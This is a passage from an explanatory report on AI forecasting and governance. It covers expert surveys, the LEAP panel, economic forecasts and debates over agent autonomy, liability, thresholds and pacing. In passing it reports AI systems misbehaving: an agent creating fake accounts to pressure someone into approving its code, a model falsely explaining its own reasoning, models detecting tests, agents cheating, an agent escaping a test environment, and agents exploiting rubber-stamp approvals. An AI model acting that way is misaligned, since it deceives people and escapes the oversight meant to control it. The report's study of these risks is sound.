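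### When surprises become a pattern

One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, because some events given a 10% chance should happen. Judging the forecaster only on those events would be unfair. The Millennium question, for example, attracts attention because AI solved the problems. The Metaculus median of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis doesn't prove poor calibration either, because a median doesn't show how much probability people gave to 2026.

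Repeated surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of overcaution than a single surprise. Suppose the events an overcautious forecaster rates at 10% actually happen 30% of the time. That forecaster is three times as likely as a well-calibrated one to be surprised by a single event, so one surprise is only weak evidence. With three independent events, the overcautious forecaster is 27 times as likely to be surprised by all of them.

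But AI forecasts are rarely independent, because one improvement in training can raise every score at once. If the four results in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the domain experts' would imply about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, if AI achieved the other three results in every world where it won olympiad gold, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the gold medal, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The four misses may therefore be closer to one big miss about the general pace of AI. The Navier-Stokes and Riemann results also came only two months apart and from the same kind of system.

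Even so, several groups of forecasters, answering different kinds of question, underestimated progress in text, programming and mathematics in 2022, 2025 and 2026. Some of this pattern arises because, before a forecast's deadline, it can be shown to be too low but not too high. That can't explain the benchmark errors in the tournament, where the deadlines had passed. It is reasonable to suspect that most expert panels have been too cautious about these subjects in recent years.

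Forecasters who learn this lesson can overcorrect. In the week after the Riemann proof, a betting market's probability that P versus NP would be solved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP, another of the Clay Institute's problems, is the question of whether every puzzle whose answer is easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although 5% had been too low.

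Moving every AI forecast earlier would have made some of them worse. Robots learned to fold laundry later than forecast, and the public worried less than expected. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. A decade later, hospitals were still competing to hire radiologists. Using AI in radiology depends on hospitals changing how they work, while a mathematician can use it to prove a theorem without waiting for such a change.

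## What experts expect of AI by the 2040s, and how far they disagree

In October 2023, Katja Grace's team repeated the researcher survey described in the last section, this time with 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Their combined answers implied an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and an even chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the final analysis, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in 2025. The answers predate reasoning models and the mathematical proofs of 2026, so they are most useful as a baseline.

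Fourteen months earlier, researchers had given much later dates: 2060 for every task and 2164 for every occupation. The date for every task had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. ChatGPT came out during those fourteen months, which probably explains part of the larger shift after 2022. But the dates for 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers had apparently changed their minds much more about the distant future than about the next few years.

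The survey's organisers ran it again in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Researchers' views on how fast AI should progress may also have changed. In 2023, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. In a newer survey, described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the results are only roughly comparable.

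### Two dates for one event

The forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. It shouldn't have been later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation too. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and both excluded work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

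Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but the questions differed in a few ways. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, which may have brought hard cases to mind. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The word "occupation" may also have led some to think of physical work, or to give the date when employers would actually replace people.

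The form of the question mattered too. Half of the respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the unprocessed answers. These are some of the medians:

| What the survey asked | Every task | Every occupation |
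|---|---|---|
| How many years until the chance reaches 50%? | 20 years | 70 years |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |

Respondents who had to name a year gave machines a 50% chance of mastering every task by 2043, while those asked directly about 2043 gave 30%. Nobody knows which way of asking produces better forecasts, so Grace's team gave both equal weight.

Adamczewski also combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single forecast keeps people from picking whichever date suits their argument. Adamczewski found that others had reported the task date far more often than the occupation date.

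The combined forecast still depends on whether the analyst uses the mean or the median. Suppose five experts put the chance by 2048 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is 31%, but the median is 5%. Grace's team used the mean, while Adamczewski used the median without being very confident that it was the better method. The experts disagree widely whichever method is used. For 2048, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave more than 60%.

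The wording of a question can matter even more when the event is unlikely. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites an experiment on the risk of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

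That is a reason for caution about the 2023 survey, in which the median researcher gave advanced AI a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question, of causing human extinction or something similarly bad. But the experiment tested college graduates in general, and AI researchers may be more used to probabilities. Researchers who had thought more about the risks also tended to give higher numbers, so Grace's team doubts that examples would have lowered the researchers' answers as drastically.

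### Researchers expect AI to surprise them

In the 2023 survey, about 650 researchers also judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. According to an earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), 82% thought it likely or very likely that some would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought the same of frequently behaving in ways that surprise people. The median researcher gave only one trait, taking actions to gain power, less than an even chance.

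Surprising behaviour can be welcome or unwelcome. An AI system might achieve a goal in an unexpected way by finding a proof nobody had thought of, or by creating fake accounts to press a stranger into approving its code, as Mythos 5 did. The researchers' answers don't show which kind they expect, but they suggest that most people who build and study AI don't expect to be able to foresee everything it does, even in twenty years.

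Respondents also estimated the chance that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical AI system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its decision-making in a way people could understand. Of the 912 who answered, 61% gave this less than a 40% chance, and 20% gave it more than a 60% chance. Claude's false account of how it adds, described earlier, is an example of an AI explaining itself incorrectly.

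For 2043, the median researcher saw an even chance that "at least some" of the best AI systems "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". The question for 2028 was about typical systems, so someone could give the median answer to both questions without expecting any improvement.

### What the LEAP panel expected in 2026

LEAP has an advantage over one-off surveys because the same people can answer the same question again later. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions as its experts.

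Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report defines AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", so it is not entirely clear how good the system has to be.

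The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the futures in which the panel never agrees. Including them lowers each probability:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, so it is misleading to say that "experts expect AGI by 2050". This date is approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people.

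LEAP's date is later than the 2023 survey's 2047, although its standard is easier in most respects. The standard excludes physical work, and AI can meet it while failing a tenth of the tasks and costing more than a person. It is stricter only in comparing AI with the best tenth of professionals. Given the easier standard and two and a half years of rapid progress, one would expect an earlier date. The most likely explanation is that the date depends as much on who answers and how the organisers ask as on recent progress.

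LEAP repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Panelists used a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Across all participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The survey closed before AI solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September, so the forecasts don't reflect that result.

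The institute's next survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), covered serious accidents and attacks. The table combines answers from both surveys.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
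| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The public is more pessimistic about AI overall but considers a major accident or attack much less likely. This may be because people who expect AI to advance slowly also expect it to be less able to do damage. Superforecasters, who were the more cautious group in 2022, now expect the eight-hour milestone two years earlier than the experts do.

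Experts' estimates of the chance of a much larger disaster depend heavily on the pace of progress. If AI advances slowly until 2030, the median expert gives a 1% chance that by 2050 an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If it advances rapidly, the median estimate is 5%.

### The 23% that was not a probability

LEAP's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and book a family holiday. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

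But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each version as the best match to reality. Bouchard pointed out that this percentage isn't a probability. A prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert thinks 80% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 10% will choose "rapid" anyway. On average, the expert should expect

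(0.2 × 80%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 24%

of the panel to choose "rapid". Another expert might be certain that progress will be mixed and that 24% of the panel will call it rapid. Both give the same answer, though only the first sees any chance of clearly rapid progress. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

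Bouchard also objected that even the slow version was "extremely aggressive", and that presenting it as the minimum could push people's answers upwards. LEAP co-author Connacher Murphy replied that people who expected less could still choose it as the closest match, and that some panelists thought the slow version had already come true.

Developments in mathematics have since supported Murphy's view. In the slow scenario, people still make almost all genuine scientific breakthroughs in 2030, but AI had already solved the Navier-Stokes problem by September 2026. The question was still flawed, because experts who thought AI was about to stall had no way to say so, and the survey couldn't count them.

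### What a median cannot show

Murphy and colleagues split the variation in LEAP's forecasts into two parts:

total variation = uncertainty within each expert's forecast + disagreement between experts

Each accounts for roughly half, so even if the experts argued until they all agreed, about half of the uncertainty would remain.

Experts' professions explain little of their disagreement. In LEAP's first three surveys, 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%) between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical about AI progress than people who work for AI companies.

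A large survey can measure researchers' average opinion precisely, even if that opinion is a poor forecast. Surveying more people helps cancel errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove an error they all share. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred over the 18 months to October 2026.

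The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation didn't mention risk, and respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same 5% median for extinction as everyone else. Those are good reasons to doubt that the result came from worried researchers being more likely to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, a separate problem that these findings don't address. People who expected little from AI are less likely to have made a career of it.

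A panel can show how widely informed people disagree, but not that the middle answer is right. LEAP's most useful result for someone planning for the 2040s may be its range. The median expert's answers imply about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039 and a two in five chance that it comes after 2065 or never.

### How fast AI advances, and how much that changes

People may disagree about the economy of 2050 because they disagree about how capable AI will be, or about what capable AI would do to an economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two sources of disagreement in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants first forecast how the US economy would develop, then forecast it again assuming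 slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030, using scenarios similar to LEAP's.

The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly economic growth in the late 2040s.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, but even assuming it happened, the median economist expected economic growth to be only one percentage point higher than otherwise. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or some 10 million lost jobs. Economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, infrastructure shortages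 and the history of earlier technologies in support of moderate forecasts.

The economists' growth forecasts spread out when they all assume rapid AI progress, which suggests that their disagreement is not mainly about its pace. Leaving out the lowest and highest tenth, their combined forecasts for growth up to 2030 run from 0.7% to 4.6% overall, and from 1.2% to 6.4% if progress is rapid. For the late 2040s, the typical economist who assumes rapid progress gives a range of 1% to 7%. An economy takes 70 years to double at 1% a year and ten years at 7%.

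That range includes each economist's own uncertainty, so Karger and colleagues also broke the variation down statistically. They concluded that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they expect it to arrive at different times. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite.

Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the survey, which took eight hours on average, so the result rests on a small group. Respondents also had to consider a world that most of them don't expect, and their forecasts for it may be less careful. Still, the result suggests that knowing reliably when AGI will arrive would resolve less of the disagreement about the economy than one might expect.

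### Where individual forecasters differ

The AI Futures Project is among the groups that expect the fastest progress. Its November 2026 update put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By August it had already stopped relying on METR's time horizon alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long the horizon must be for AI to automate programming, or whether any length would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

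The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards that group in 2026. Earlier that year, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

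This argument is weakest in generalizing from mathematics to other fields. A computer can check a proof, which makes it easy to train a model on mathematics and to know when it has succeeded. Much of AI research is similar, because researchers can measure whether a new method lowers a model's error. But choosing what to study is harder to check, and so is the work of a diplomat or a nurse. In November, models still did poorly on METR's tasks that required judgement.

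Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published the same month as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid feedback loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that research depends on experiments and computing power as well as thinking, so automating the thinking alone would speed it up less than people expect.

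A median of 2040 is cautious only compared with the other forecasts in this group. It is 76 years earlier than the date researchers gave in 2023 for automating every occupation. In a 2024 paper cited by Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also gave roughly even odds of explosive economic growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Many economists, by contrast, think very capable AI could arrive fairly soon but doubt that it would raise growth by much.

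The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will come slowly. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. In their view, invention can be fast while adoption takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also argue that people can keep control of AI during this slow process, and that policy should aim more at resilience, the ability to absorb shocks, than at preventing one particular disaster.

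The proofs of 2026 don't refute this view, because AI can prove theorems without being widely adopted. AI research inside an AI company is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. The company is both developer and user, and can adopt a new tool the day it works, so slow adoption elsewhere may not slow AI development much.

Short-term results have not shown which side is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, in the forecasts for 2025 described earlier, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. By the end of 2028 it should be clearer whether Patel was right about AI researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about hospitals, and benchmarks won't show whether they are.

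## Arguments about how much autonomy to allow under uncertainty

A bank regulator who must decide this year whether AI agents may move customers' money can't wait until 2028 to see whose forecasts were right. But the regulator can choose how much autonomy to allow. An agent could be allowed to move money only when a clerk tells it to, prepare transfers for a clerk to approve, or work overnight without supervision.

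### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to work without user involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Keeps full control throughout |
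| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts of the task | Can take over the agent's part at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | Can pause it and request changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Can approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Can read its logs and switch it off |

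Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its abilities. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. The level also doesn't indicate how much harm an agent could do, since one that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised without endangering anyone.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether an action is reversible depends on the action itself, not on who approved it. A regulator could therefore set autonomy levels for actions instead of for whole agents. It might allow level 5 for transfers between a customer's own accounts, which the bank can reverse, but only level 4 for payments abroad.

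On this scale, the user can be another AI system, so an agent can be at level 4 even if no person ever approves anything. A law that requires approval therefore has to specify who must give it.

Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment, and engineers use a similar one for self-driving cars. The same label can mean different things on different scales. The "consultant" is the person at level 3 of Feng's scale, but the AI at level 2 of a scale by Morris and colleagues that appears in *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

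### Acting too early or too late

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators, in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may get stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law firm Wiggin quotes the report as saying that progress until 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or "accelerate dramatically", so governments also don't know how long they can safely wait.

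The scholar David Collingridge described an older version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what needs changing, and by the time they do, change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. By the time the larger problems were obvious, people had built towns around the car.

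Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Decisions to use AI agents may become harder to correct over time, even if the technology stays the same. A hospital that lets an agent schedule its operations can easily return to human scheduling after a month, but after five years it may employ nobody who knows how to do the job.

People who favour early action often appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that stronger versions of the principle give no guidance, because precautions have risks too. For example, if an AI system would catch fatal infections that nurses miss, banning it as a precaution would cause some deaths.

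The Rio version avoids this objection because it calls for cost-effective measures, which means weighing the harm a precaution does. It also gives extra weight to irreversible damage, such as harm from a model that nobody can recall because thousands of people have downloaded its parameters. A needless rule is easier to undo because Parliament can repeal it. But rules aren't fully reversible either, since companies that have paid to comply with one may lobby to keep it, and repeal doesn't help patients who died in the meantime.

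### Should governments wait for evidence?

Some argue that governments shouldn't regulate AI until they have evidence of harm. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that wrongly told American and British politicians that researchers had solved the black-box problem, published an essay called *Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst*. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, similarly said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

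Past forecasts give this view some support. If hospitals had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 and stopped training radiologists, they would now have a serious shortage. Hinton was a leading expert and was right that AI would improve enormously, but his confident prediction was still a poor basis for policy.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, particularly new or hard-to-measure ones. They point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to report incidents, document models and let outsiders assess them.

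The comparison with tobacco persuades only people who already think AI is dangerous, because companies make the same request for evidence whether or not the fears about their products are justified. But the argument for rules that produce evidence doesn't depend on the comparison, since the evidence could just as well show that a fear is unfounded.

These rules also address the problem that AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence. The public knows about Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning because Google chose to disclose it, while Anthropic kept most of METR's best evidence about its research private.

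The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In *Science* in 2025, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argued that evidence should guide AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. People who want evidence first have a much weaker case if they oppose rules that would produce it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants the courts to discipline AI companies through product liability, instead of an approval regime. The advantage is that no official has to predict which systems are dangerous. The company, which knows its product best, decides how careful to be and pays if the product causes harm.

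Liability works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, even though doing so would prevent $10 billion of expected damage.

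Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and he does not want compliance with the regulations to shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and agrees on both points, though he criticises much else in Amodei's essay.

### Resilience instead of drastic rules

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience than try to prevent one particular disaster. A bank that can detect and reverse suspicious transfers is safer whether they come from a faulty agent, a hacker or a dishonest clerk, so it doesn't have to know which of these will be the main problem in 2040.

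They oppose drastic measures such as restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies. They argue that this would concentrate power, and that one fault could affect everyone if all depend on the same few systems. As training gets cheaper, governments would also need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce the restriction.

Resilience helps only with harm from which people can recover, such as the theft of a deposit that a bank can refund. No government could reverse a pandemic that someone started with AI's help. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences against misuse outside the model. For example, an attacker still needs materials, so companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, which works whichever model the attacker used.

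That reply is weaker for harm that an agent could do entirely through computers, because an attack may take only hours but defences may take years to improve. It also assumes that adoption will be slow enough for people to learn from small accidents, and AI companies may adopt their own models too quickly for this to happen. Resilience would be useful in almost any future, but relying on it alone is a gamble that the first serious accident will be survivable.

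### Should full autonomy be off limits?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue for a fixed limit on autonomy. They reviewed research and the marketing of AI products, and concluded that more risks arise as people give up more control to an agent.

A model's errors can do more harm when it has more autonomy. A model that misreads an invoice gives the clerk a wrong figure, which the clerk may notice. If the model can also choose which tools to use, it may open the wrong account. If it then carries out a dozen more steps by itself, each one builds on the mistake. Criminals can also exploit an agent's access by slipping it instructions to send them confidential information.

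Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents also become more useful as they need less guidance. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. But they worked from descriptions and examples and did not measure how often harm occurs at each level of autonomy, so their analysis can't show at which level the risks start to outweigh the benefits.

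They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond the limits its developers set. This differs from level 5 on Feng's scale. A programming agent that writes new code but asks before running it is at level 4, while a simple program that sorts email and gives users no way to intervene could be at level 5. A law based on either definition would miss some agents that worry supporters of the other.

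Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see possible exceptions for work in a closed environment where the agent can't affect the outside world, and for work so complex that users would add more errors than they removed. In the trial described earlier, GPT-4 alone scored much higher on diagnosis than doctors who had access to it, so requiring a doctor to make the final decision could sometimes lead to worse decisions.

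Supporters of a limit can answer that human control is meant to catch rare errors as well as improve accuracy in ordinary cases. A doctor who adds nothing on 99 days may notice on the hundredth that the system has confused two patients, but only if the doctor is still paying attention. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 2,000 is harmful, the approver will see a harmful request about once every ten days, after approving some 2,000 harmless ones. Feng and colleagues call the likely result "meaningless rubber stamping", and warn that a misaligned agent could exploit it to get risky actions approved.

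People would probably review an agent's requests for approval more carefully if it made fewer of them, and only for actions that nobody can undo. The agent would then have to recognise those actions, unless the developer lists them in advance.

A ban on *developing* fully autonomous agents would also be hard to enforce. Because autonomy is a design choice, a user can turn a level 4 agent into something close to level 5 with a short program that approves every request it makes. Inspectors who examined only the model would find nothing wrong. A ban on *using* such agents for certain purposes, such as making payments from a pension fund, would be easier to check, because the fund can show who approved each payment.

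### Thresholds set in advance

Governments or companies can decide in advance what must happen if AI reaches a certain ability, instead of fixing one permanent limit. Under an "if-then" commitment, for example, a developer whose model can break into a bank's network without help might have to secure the model's parameters against theft before training a stronger one.

A safeguard tied to a threshold can take effect without anyone having to predict when a model will reach it, which is a considerable advantage given forecasters' record. Most of the AI Digest forecasters didn't expect OpenAI to raise its danger rating for weapons in 2025, but a safeguard tied to that rating would still have taken effect as soon as OpenAI raised it.

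The approach requires a test that people can trust, which is harder to achieve when models detect that they are being tested. A statement on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, carried by the news agency AAP, describes the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

A threshold can also measure the wrong thing. Feng and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have based some thresholds on whether an AI system can complete certain tasks autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. An agent that earns money by itself would meet such a threshold, but one that does the same after a user clicks "approve" once would not, even though the two are about equally dangerous.

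They suggest that an outside body, such as UK AISI or METR, should test agents and certify the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or surroundings. This is sensible because agents behave differently in new surroundings, but Vaid's experiments suggest that it could become demanding. Adding one sentence made many agents cheat, and no agency could re-examine an agent every time someone edited its instructions.

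In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, that AI companies agree on industry-wide limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

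Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post. That is too harsh as a criticism of movable limits in general, since a speed limit that rises when engineers improve the road is still a limit. But a limit needs a number and someone to enforce it, and OpenAI's proposal has neither yet. The choice of measure is also disputed. OpenAI favours perplexity, but Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity takes no account of reinforcement learning, which adds many of a model's practical skills.

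### Slowing the pace

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Its follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), sets out principles for a law, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside AI companies.

The law would also slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The government could also block training or releases. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the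 company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and writes, "You need to stop the car!" He had first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50 km/h, but changed the figure to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

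Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would then add up to 84 days, and the proposed law's wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited. So the law might provide a useful amount of extra time, but Anthropic's voluntary version would provide very little.

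Amodei rejects halting AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes that companies can build it safely. Much of the dispute is about whether they can. Developing AI more slowly while watching for danger is reasonable if careful work can make the risk very small. But Häggström thinks nobody can tell where the danger begins at any speed, in which case slowing down only postpones disaster. The evidence on interpretability and testing doesn't settle this, because researchers can detect some problems but also miss important ones.

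A company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. OpenAI said that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Both companies therefore want rules that bind everyone.

Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets the government to regulate in its favour. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many small businesses that customise models can't. Fixed costs do take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs $10 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $20 million spends half.

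A law could meet Sacks's objection by applying only to the few companies that train the most advanced models. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small developers would leave that risk unaddressed, but Sacks would be partly right if the law covered them. Legislators could reduce the conflict by basing the rules on what a model can do, although small developers would then have to pay to test their models.

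Some people who don't oppose regulation are also suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concludes that people like Amodei should have less power over the pace, whereas Sacks concludes that there should be no such regime. A rule can benefit a large company and still make the public safer, so the companies' motives are a good reason to let someone else write the details, but not to reject the idea.

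### Choosing without agreed probabilities

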